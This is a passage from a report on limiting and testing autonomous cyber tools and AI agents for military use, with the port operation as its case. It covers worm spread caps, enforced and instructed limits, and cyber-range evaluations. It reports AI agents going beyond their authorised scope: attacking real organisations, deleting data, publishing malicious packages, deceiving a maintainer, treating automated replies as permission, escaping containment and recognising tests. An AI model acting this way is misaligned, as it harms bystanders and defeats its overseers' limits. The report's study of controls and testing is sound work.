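The limits on spread were much weaker. Stuxnet deleted itself from a USB drive after the drive had infected three computers, and it copied itself to a new drive only if the computer's infection was less than 21 days old. But the cap of three applied to each drive, so a newly infected computer could infect another drive, which could then infect three more computers. Symantec describes no similar cap on its spread through local networks, where it had several other ways to copy itself.

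Stuxnet's expiry date was 24 June 2012, after which it would not install itself on another computer or copy itself to a USB drive. One of its methods of spreading over networks had an earlier cut-off, 1 June 2011, and another would have lasted until 2030 if the general date had not come first. The worm checked all these dates against the local computer's clock. Symantec describes the 2012 date as stopping new infections, not removing existing ones, although the worm did contain an uninstall routine.

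Stuxnet spread widely long before the date arrived. By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. The infected computers had internet addresses from more than 155 countries. The count covered only computers that could contact the worm's control servers, so the true number was probably higher. An antivirus company first reported the worm in June 2010, a year after the earliest infection that Symantec could date.

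Symantec could also trace part of the worm's route because the worm stored a list of the computers it had passed through. Its analysts reconstructed about 12,000 infections from 3,280 samples and traced them all to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The 12,000 computers belonged to 1,800 network domains. The analysts concluded that the worm had escaped through the five organisations' contacts with partners, and they called the additional infections collateral damage.

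The target check kept the physical damage narrow, but it did not keep the software off other people's computers. Those people had to find and remove it. Until they did, or until the control servers were blocked or redirected, the operators could use the hidden program to load any other code onto those computers.

The attackers had also loosened the limits on spread over time. According to McDonald and colleagues, the early version spread only through project files for industrial controllers, whereas later versions were more aggressive and also spread through USB drives and Windows networks. They infer that the early version had not fully achieved what the attackers wanted. If they are right, the attackers loosened the limit because it was keeping them from their target, and any military command would feel the same pressure.

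The early version had an expiry date too, 4 July 2009. The attackers compiled its successor twelve days earlier, on 22 June. An expiry date therefore ends only one version, and the campaign can continue unless somebody has to justify each renewal. The early version also stopped contacting its control servers in January 2009, nearly six months before it was due to stop spreading. A safer design would make the software stop spreading before its operators lose contact with it.

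### The Morris worm and NotPetya

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm, which was supposed to spread quietly through the early internet. On reaching a computer, the worm checked whether another copy was already running and normally quit if it found one. Morris feared that administrators would fake the presence of a copy to keep the worm out, so he weakened this limit by making the worm install itself anyway one time in seven.

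He underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. At one in seven, a computer the worm reached 70 times would end up with about ten surplus copies. Thousands of machines slowed down or became unusable, and administrators noticed within hours. The exception was a reasonable way to keep the worm alive, but it defeated the purpose of the limit. Stuxnet's designers faced a similar conflict between reaching the target and containing the spread.

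NotPetya caused much more damage. In June 2017 it entered companies through an update to an accounting program widely used in Ukraine, then spread through their internal networks on its own. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. The attackers chose to start in Ukraine, but many of the companies' networks extended far beyond it. The Danish shipping group Maersk lost computer systems around the world, and some of its port terminals stopped handling containers. Victims noticed almost at once because their computers stopped working. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying gave victims no reliable way to recover their files.

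Stuxnet checked that it had reached its intended target before causing physical damage, which kept that damage narrow. NotPetya had no such check. Its starting point limited its targets only roughly, and that limit failed as soon as the program crossed an internal network link to another country. It is not publicly known whether the attackers expected this or didn't care.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that concerns about the unintended consequences of runaway cyber weapons may be exaggerated and that the effects may be temporary. It argues that researchers should study both the attack and how people and organisations behave afterwards. Stuxnet fits this view fairly well, since Microsoft and other companies closed the flaws it used and most of its accidental victims suffered no physical damage. NotPetya fits it badly, because companies such as Maersk recovered only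 at great expense, and fresh food in transit could spoil before systems were repaired.

### The arithmetic of a cap on copies

If each copy of a program may try to make three more, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, a copy produces 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new copies on average. The next round averages 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 copies, and each later round averages 0.9 times the one before. Including the starting machine, the expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 machines.

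If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, the average rises to 1.2 and every round is larger than the last. After 20 rounds, the expected total is about 225 machines, and the formula sets no upper limit, even though the software never exceeds its cap of three.

| Copies each copy may make | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average number of new copies | Expected total, with the first machine |
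|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

With a cap of three, an outbreak grows if the success rate is above one in three. Planners can estimate that rate only from tests or earlier operations, and an error of a few percentage points may be the difference between a small outbreak and a large one. A cap of two leaves more room for error, because growth requires a success rate above one half.

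Results also vary widely around the average of ten. At a success rate of 0.3, the first copy makes no further copies in about a third of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Other cases reach dozens of machines, and the standard deviation is about 25. At a rate of 0.4, the chain still dies out by chance in about 56 per cent of cases. In the remaining 44 per cent, growth continues until the copies reach an expiry date or run out of new hosts, unless a stop command reaches every copy.

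The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice the chance varies between networks, because an organisation tends to run the same software on many machines. If one network in three is weak enough for 90 per cent of attempts to succeed, and the rest block all of them, the overall success rate is still 30 per cent. But inside a weak network each copy makes 2.7 more on average, so the outbreak grows quickly.

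As a rough comparison, Stuxnet's 10 initial infections led to about 12,000 known infections, or 1,200 each. An outbreak grows when each infection causes more than one other on average. To reach that total without growth, each Stuxnet infection would have had to cause an average of about 0.999 others. The average was more likely above one for much of the time, although the 12,000 includes only the infections found in Symantec's samples.

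A better cap limits generations as well as copies. If the first copy may make three, each of those may make three more, and the software then stops, the total can't exceed 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 machines, whatever the success rate. Each copy needs only its own generation number, so the copies don't have to communicate. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Perkovich, Adams and colleagues, 2021) argues that major powers must make their offensive operations more predictable to reduce systemic risk in cyberspace, and such a cap would also serve that aim. The cap still fails if a programming error resets the generation number, or if operators release the software again whenever it stops short.

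### Instructed and enforced limits for AI agents

Stuxnet's target check was part of the program, so it ran every time. An operator can give an AI agent the same kind of limit in ordinary words, for example by telling it to leave the cranes alone. The language model then works out its next step from text that includes this instruction along with file names, error messages and anything an adversary has left for the agent to read. The instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but does not block it.

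An enforced limit works outside the model. A firewall can drop any traffic to the crane controllers. The agent's account can be allowed to read files but not change them, and its toolset can omit a delete function. These measures still work if the model misinterprets an instruction or stops following it during a long task. Instructions are still useful because they can express conditions that a firewall can't, such as "stop if a hospital seems to be using the server", but they should only supplement the enforced limits.

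*AgenticCyOps* (Mitra, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of enforced limits for groups of agents that defend company networks. An agent can use only approved tools, and only with the permissions its current task requires. Any extra permissions are temporary and require a separate check. Before any tool runs, the agent must submit its plan, the chosen tool and the exact settings. An independent component compares this proposal with the organisation's policy and the agent's past behaviour, then approves it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

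The design also protects the agent's memory, because a false entry can influence every later decision until somebody finds it, whereas a bad command does its damage once. For a military agent, the most important entry is the description of the target, which is safest in a file that the agent can read but can't change.

Mitra and colleagues traced four typical attacks through their design and concluded that it would stop three of them within the first two steps. They also calculated that, compared with a system in which the agents share access freely, it removes at least 72 per cent of the points where an attacker could exploit one component's trust in another. Both results support the case for outside checks, but they come from an analysis of the design and don't show how often a working agent breaks an instructed limit or an enforced one.

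The independent component that does the checking in this design may consist of AI agents, and text that misleads one language model could also mislead a second. A short fixed program that compares an address with a list avoids this weakness, but it can't determine whether a server is used to treat patients.

Enforced limits can also fail, for example when an administrator leaves an old account with too many rights or the software that enforces the limit has a flaw. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* recounts that in the 2026 Hugging Face case a model escaped the closed environment built to contain it, and that the company detected the intrusion almost at once with the help of AI agents. Designers should therefore use several independent limits and monitor the boundary even when it seems secure.

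Attackers also find limits harder to enforce, because they don't control the firewalls and accounts on an enemy's network as a defender does on its own. If the model runs on the attacker's own computers and sends its commands through a gateway there, the gateway can enforce the limits. If the agent runs on the enemy's machines, the limits have to be in fixed code around the model, deployed with the agent. A gateway at home would be no help to a tool such as ECHOTRIBBLE in a system cut off from outside networks, where the quality of that code matters more than the agent's instructions. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) lists persistent reliability problems among the obstacles to the safe and controlled use of AI in cyber operations, and says that they affect defenders and responsible actors.

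### SecODD and the operating limits of self-driving cars

Regulators of self-driving cars use the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as on motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a paper from South Korea's National Security Research Institute and Soongsil University in Seoul, applies this idea to the question of when software that defends computer networks should be allowed to take a particular action by itself.

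Their boundary has four dimensions, and they give an example of how a company might fill them in.

| Dimension | Allowed in the example | Forbidden in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Machines not used for live services; isolated test accounts | Accounts that run live systems; services for customers |
| Time | Normal supervised operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, data migration, new releases and periods when changes are banned |
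| Data | Public and internal data of low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
| Actions | Observe, raise an alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Cancel every user's login details; change rules that affect other organisations |

An organisation authorises combinations of these values rather than each value separately. It might allow the software to isolate a test machine but not the payroll server on a normal afternoon, and neither of them during a data migration. This is more precise than a single list of forbidden actions, but the software needs much more information about what each machine is for, how sensitive its data is and what work the staff have planned that day.

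Kang and colleagues also define four levels of control. At the lowest, the software only advises. At the next, it may take actions that it can reverse within a fixed time. The third covers actions with serious consequences, which need authorisation in advance and a review afterwards. The last is a halt, in which the software keeps as little authority as possible. If information about planned work is missing or out of date, the software drops back to advising, which is a sensible safe state for a defender because people can still act on the advice.

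The framework requires a rehearsed way to undo every reversible action. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its permission to act until a later rehearsal succeeds. The framework also requires records that the agent can't rewrite and at least two independent ways for a person to halt it.

Two invented incidents show how the framework works. In one, staff are moving data as planned, which renames large numbers of files on an important server. The software misclassifies this as ransomware and isolates the machine, and customers lose a service. In the other, a maintenance error makes clocks drift apart, so login codes that depend on the time stop working. The software misclassifies the failed logins as an attack and locks out every legitimate user.

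Kang and colleagues then audit each incident. The file case fails on the boundary, because nobody had entered the migration into it, but passes on records, human intervention and recovery. They would require two independent signs of ransomware before the software isolates a machine, and would have it only give advice if it lacks information about planned work. For the lockout, they would remove the power to cancel all login details and use narrower measures, such as limiting the rate of attempts or blocking one source.

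This helps only if the two signs are independent. A large, harmless data migration might rename files, increase disk activity and set off several alarms at once. The framework also contains an exception that could undo the remedy. A severe ransomware warning, together with recent proof that the system is in a trustworthy state, may temporarily allow the software to isolate live systems that are normally off limits, and in the file case the severe warning was wrong.

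After an incident, the framework gives the organisation a score for its share of the responsibility:

L = α × B + β × (1 − P) + γ × M

B is 1 if the action lay outside the boundary and 0 if it didn't. P is the probability that a qualified person could have intervened in time. M is 1 if the organisation had broken the framework's conditions for due care, such as keeping proper records and rehearsing recovery. The weights α, β and γ are policy choices. If all three are 1, an action outside the boundary with a 90 per cent chance of intervention and no broken conditions scores 1 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.1. The same action inside the boundary scores 0.1. Kang and colleagues intend the score for organising an investigation, not for calculating damages.

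Their audit matrix, the table of passes and failures for the two incidents, illustrates the idea but, as they say, does not measure results in the field. They applied their rules to assumptions they had written, and the pass marks, such as having 95 per cent of the required records available, are defaults that each organisation can change. The matrix shows that an auditor could use the framework to reach a clear finding, but not that companies using it would have fewer outages. To test that, a company could let the software recommend actions for several months without carrying them out, and count how many harmful recommendations the boundary would have blocked.

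The comparison with cars also has weak points, some of which Kang and colleagues acknowledge. A crash happens in one place, but the harm from a defensive action can spread through shared providers to many organisations. Opponents also attack the limits and the records themselves. The framework is written for defenders, such as a company that can give its own software a calendar of planned maintenance. An attacking force has the additional problem that an enemy port won't supply such a calendar.

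### Limits for the port operation

The cyber command should run the model on its own computers and send every command through a gateway there. The gateway should be a fixed program that lets the agent read from the port's machines but change only one of them. If the connection drops, the agent stops by default because no further commands can reach the port. This arrangement is slower than placing the agent inside the port's network, and the constant traffic may be easier to notice. Commanders who need stealth may reject it, but they would then depend on code inside the port that they can't correct while the link is down.

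The target check should confirm that the server's name matches, that the military loading schedule is on the machine, and that the container booking service is not. The gateway should repeat the check immediately before the agent disables anything. If two machines match, or none does, the agent should change nothing and report to the operator.

The cap on copies should be zero, because the authorisation forbids changes on any machine except the target, and installing a copy is a change. If the command allowed each copy to attempt three more, with a success rate of 0.3, it should expect the software to reach ten machines, nine of them outside the scope. An expiry time limits spread only if few rounds of copying fit into the period. At a success rate of 0.4, with a new round every half hour, the expected total after six hours would be about 48 machines. With a round every ten minutes, it would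 be more than 4,000, so the software would probably run out of vulnerable machines in the port before it expired.

The authorisation ends at seven in the morning by the command's clock, not the port's. From then on, the gateway should block all new changes except a prepared restart of the server, in case the operation has gone wrong. The authorisation must include this exception in advance. So that a restart can restore the loading service, the agent should pause the service and leave its data and backups intact. Because the gateway keeps the log at home, the command can remove temporary files from the port without destroying the record.

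If the engineer misses a link between the logistics server and the cranes, none of these limits will detect it. If the agent can read the cranes' activity, the gateway could monitor it as a fallback and restart the server when the cranes stop.

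## Testing the system and its limits before use

Before launch, a command can check for a missed link between the logistics server and the cranes by running the agent on a copy of the port's network. Engineers call such a copy a cyber range, a closed network for training and tests where a mistake harms nobody outside. Tests should separately measure how well the agent does its task and whether it stays within its scope. Some of the most capable agents that researchers tested in 2026 did badly at staying within scope.

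### The order of the tests

Testers should first write the scope so precisely that two people reading the same log would agree on whether the agent broke it. "Make changes only on the logistics server and only before 7 a.m." is precise enough, while "avoid harm to the port" is too vague. They should also set the pass mark before the first run, because a team that is behind schedule will find reasons to excuse a failure it has already seen.

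Next they build the range. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this. AISI started with public capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must find a hidden piece of data called the flag. These were too simple and unrealistic, and they barely represented the monitoring that a real defender does. AISI then built its own ranges, with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. A range for the port operation would also need the booking server with almost the same name, and simulated cranes that stop when they no longer receive data.

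Before the agent runs, someone should complete the task on the range by the intended route. If nobody can, the agent can succeed only by leaving its scope. Testers should create that situation only deliberately, to see whether the agent gives up.

Testing whether an agent stays within its scope requires a comparison, so *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark from the AI security firm Dreadnode, sets each task in two versions. The first states no scope and measures whether the agent can do the task. The second states a scope that puts the flag out of bounds. An agent that returns the flag has certainly broken the scope, so a short fixed program can count these violations. The count is a minimum, because an agent may leave its scope without finding the flag. When an agent doesn't return the flag, a second agent reads the record of the run and estimates whether the first left its scope.

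*AgentCyberRange* (2026), by contrast, tells the agent that all actions in the environment are authorised and urges it to use as much of its 500-round budget as possible. These instructions suit a test of ability, but a high score is no evidence that the agent would respect a boundary.

Testers should then test each built-in limit with the others switched off. If the gateway, the account permissions and the agent's instructions are all active and nothing goes wrong, testers can't tell which worked, and one may be broken. For fixed limits, a simple program can replace the agent and send thousands of forbidden commands in an hour.

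Testing limits separately also takes far fewer attempts than testing them together. To show directly that two limits will both fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a joint failure. To show that each limit fails no more than once in 100, they need only about 300 attempts per limit without a failure, and multiplying the two rates gives the same 1 in 10,000. This calculation is valid only if the limits fail independently. They would not if, for example, the agent and the gateway both relied on the same wrong target description, which would defeat both limits at once.

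Next, testers can introduce faults and hostile inputs, such as cutting the connection for twenty minutes, setting a clock wrong, supplying an old map, or planting a file with instructions to attack the cranes. They should also check what the agent does when it gets stuck. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent that could not reach its targets attacked the range itself, including the platform that hosted it and the defending agent's machine, until the researchers declared these out of scope. In one experiment, it also obtained the defending agent's administrator credentials because both agents ran from the same management machine. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

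The team should repeat the tests after every update to the model, its instructions, its tools or the gateway. To do that, it needs an exact record of what it tested. *AgentCyberRange* lists the agent software, its version, the model snapshot and the service that ran it. Some snapshots are dated, but others have only a model name, so readers couldn't tell from the name whether the supplier had later changed the model.

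### What a range leaves out

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers planted no route into the protected systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, still took control of the research network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 per cent on this range.

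Press accounts of a single run can mislead. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from the Turkish state broadcaster, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 5 hours 18 minutes for $50. But Help Net Security reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The range was easier for the models to attack than a live network in some ways and harder in others. It had automated protection but no security team to notice the attack and respond, and some of Windows' own defences were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. But it also lacked the ageing machines and forgotten accounts that help real intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the range may be more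 secure than many live networks. He also warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI ran the tests without internet access, so the mistake distorted the measurement but couldn't put anyone outside the tests at risk.

When a test checks whether an agent stays within its scope, the lack of ordinary users in the test range matters more than the lack of defenders. A small, simple range tends to understate the harm to bystanders, even if it measures the agent's skill well, because it leaves out systems the agent could disrupt, such as a clinic's.

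Results also depend on what the testers tell the agent. Dotterrer and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, exploited 87 per cent of known flaws when they had the published descriptions, but did poorly on flaws that nobody had described to them. Planners should expect a similar drop if the agent has a perfect network map on the test range but a three-week-old one in the operation.

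Test runs can also be too short. AISI has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes what it can do. Anthropic put its Mythos Preview model through a new 24-hour review before staff began using it widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. It concludes that control should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment with repeated authorisation. That is hard to apply to an attack, because the agent can't have a trial period on an enemy network, although a command can give it read-only access at first.

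### AISI's evidence on scope

In July 2026 AISI compared two cyber ranges by running a security challenge 122 times with agents built on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers left the agents connected to the live internet so that the agents could download tools. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block attack activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

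The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to catch breaches of scope while the test was running.

The test design was partly to blame. OpenAI, whose model was involved in one of the ten runs, notes that the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions.

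Two models took all 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them.

AISI then built a way to test for the same behaviour without risk to outsiders. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 100 scenarios, each run five times. In a typical scenario, the agent gets a hard security challenge, a summary of earlier failed attempts, and what looks like an accidental internet connection. Everything it encounters is simulated, and another language model generates the replies from the network and the people on it. The researchers counted how often the agent attacked public software projects outside its scope. It typically picked a project whose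 code the target seemed to use, because planting malicious code there would let it solve the challenge.

A pre-release GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to such a project in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. These figures include attempts that the simulated maintainer refused. The rise over three successive models shows why each version needs its own test, even if the previous one had a clean result.

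Clearer instructions helped a great deal. The standard prompt listed the networks in scope. Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" in the ten scenarios that had provoked the most violations, and attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A command should include that sentence, although attacks still occurred in 8 per cent of the runs that used it.

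In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission at least once in 82 per cent of runs and always got an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. Testers of a military agent should therefore include unanswered questions and meaningless answers among the faults they test.

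Neither the 8 per cent from the July runs nor the 29.2 per cent from the simulation is a rate for deployed systems. The July figure pools seven models on one kind of difficult task, with filters off and open internet access. The simulation used scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour, which raises its figure, but some runs ended before the agent could finish an attack, which lowers it. GPT-6 Astra's standard filters would probably have blocked many of these actions.

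That last point is less reassuring for a military attacker than for an ordinary customer. Filters that block cyber attacks would also block the mission, so a military command would probably remove them, as AISI did. In this respect, the tests may resemble military use more than commercial use.

Tests by different organisations can rank the same agents in opposite order. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI found that Astra was worse. Both results can be correct, because the tests gave the agents different opportunities to overstep, but a command that saw only one result might have picked the wrong agent for its purpose.

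### Tests that reached real organisations

AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. In four other cases, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests on a range that the testers believed was sealed. One outside partner had built the tests for Anthropic. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions also did not state which systems were in scope.

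Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model attacked unrelated accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

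Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed the fourth, from January, which came to light only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had complete logs and a strong motive to look, yet it took seven months to notice that one of its models had attacked a real target.

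Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Testers should try to reach an outside address from inside the range before every run, because an agent that has been told it is offline may still be connected. An independent team should control the outer firewall, because the people who built the range may repeat their own mistake when they check it. The Opus 4.6 case also suggests that the agent should have a working way to give up. A leak could be worse for a cyber command than for a company, because a government that finds a foreign military agent in its network may not believe that it escaped from an exercise.

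Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. When it later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Such tests are valuable, but Anthropic built this one only after the failures it was designed to detect had occurred, and the next failure may take a different form.

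### How much a number of runs can prove

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, but a repeat of the same test would give a somewhat different share. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.082 and n = 122, the interval runs from about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. Under that test's conditions, a true rate of 1 per cent would be hard to reconcile with the result, but a rate of 5 or 14 per cent would fit.

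The formula assumes that one run doesn't affect another, but some runs in AISI's test did affect later ones. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. If the 122 linked runs gave only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval would widen to roughly 3 to 23 per cent.

A system that passes every test run can still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The table shows how quickly the required number of runs grows as the acceptable failure rate falls, and how many more runs are needed if one fails.

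| Failure rate to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168 a run, so 3,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars. An army could afford that, but the team would have to repeat the series after each update. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is also not especially safe for a tool in regular use, because it would mean an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure over 200 operations (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

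Testers can also overestimate how much evidence they have if they repeat runs on the same range. If they do m runs on each range, and results on the same range have a correlation of ρ, then n runs provide about as much evidence as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With 3,000 runs spread over 100 ranges, m is 30. If ρ is 0.3, the series is equivalent to about 309 independent runs, so it can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100, rather than above 1 in 1,000. No formula can correct for a live network that is unlike any of the ranges.

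### Agents that recognise a test

The statistics also assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would in the operation, but agents can learn a lot about their surroundings. When AISI placed an open-source agent in a closed test environment, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

Suppose an agent recognises 90 per cent of test runs and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, none of the clean runs are evidence of this. Nobody knows what share of tests an agent recognises, so testers can't simply add more runs to compensate.

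An agent might also behave worse in a test because it concludes that nothing is real and nobody can get hurt. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks, and consider it the main limitation of their results. In Anthropic's repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

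That explanation would be more reassuring if models could tell simulations from real systems. In the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had first accepted the model's stated belief as the reason for its behaviour, but later concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. A military agent could make the same mistake in an enemy port, where the systems won't be labelled as real.

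This problem affects the agent's own restraint much more than the fixed limits around it. A firewall applies the same rule on a test range as in an operation, so its test results carry over fairly well if its settings stay the same. This is another reason to rely on enforced limits to prevent the worst outcomes.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results can lead a developer to hold back a model even when doing so costs money. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters article, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models.

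A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra although outside testers had seen it attack simulated targets beyond its scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and it then went through a period of restricted internal use. OpenAI added monitoring of the model's tool use for the release. It also acknowledges in the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Evidence of scope violations thus led to more safeguards for GPT-6 Astra and to the cancellation of the next model's release.

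TRT Haber reports that by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter cyber safeguards. Outsiders would need both versions' results on the same test, and the pass mark OpenAI set in advance, to judge whether shelving its predecessor reduced the danger or only delayed it. Without these, they can tell that tests influenced the decision, but not how much harm the tests prevented.

A command at war would be under even more pressure than a company with rivals to use an agent that had failed its tests. It should therefore write the pass mark into the agent's authorisation, so that a commander who wants to use it after a failure must openly change the standard.

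### Testing the port operation

The command's engineers should build the range from the newest reconnaissance and test the limits one by one.

| Limit | Test | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One machine only | A program sends commands to change every machine in turn | The gateway passes a command to any machine except the logistics server |
| Target check | The range contains no matching server, then two | The agent changes either of them |
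| Lost connection | Testers cut the link for twenty minutes at different stages | Anything changes while the link is down |
| Expiry time | Runs begin shortly before seven, with the port's clocks set wrong | Anything changes after seven by the command's clock, apart from a restart of the server |
| Protection of the cranes | The simulated cranes stop when the server does | The gateway doesn't restart the server |

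A program can run most of these tests thousands of times, but full runs with the agent take longer. Three hundred runs of six hours each, on 20 copies of the range at once, would take just under four days. If the runs are independent and none has a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100.

But the map is uncertain, so the engineers should vary the range instead of repeating one version. They could build 30 versions with different links between the logistics server, the booking system and the cranes, and run the agent ten times on each. If runs on the same version have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 runs provide as much information as about 81 independent ones, which gives an upper bound of nearly 4 per cent. This bound is weaker than 1 in 100, but it better reflects the uncertainty about the map. Varying the range also gives the engineers a better chance of finding a dangerous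 link they hadn't thought of.

The commander can reduce the remaining doubt by running the operation in stages. For the first hour or two, the agent only reads, and the engineer compares the port's real connections with those on the range. If they differ in a way the tests didn't cover, the agent should change nothing that night. If the supplier updates the model on the afternoon before launch, the command should use the version it tested or postpone the operation.

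## Reviewing whether the system can be used lawfully

The commander in the port case now has test results, but they don't settle whether a state may lawfully use such an agent at all. The state decides that through a legal review before first use. Unlike the legal adviser's later work, which covers one plan for one night, the review covers every operation in which the state expects to use the agent, so an error in it can recur in all of them.

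### Who must review, and what

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds the more than 170 states that have ratified the protocol. When one of them studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies whether the state writes its own software or buys it from a contractor.

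The Protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means of warfare" or "method of warfare". A weapon is generally an instrument designed or used to cause harm or damage. Means of warfare also include the platforms and equipment that make an attack possible, and methods are the tactics and procedures for using them. Each state applies its own definitions, so it can keep a cyber tool out of review by defining the terms narrowly.

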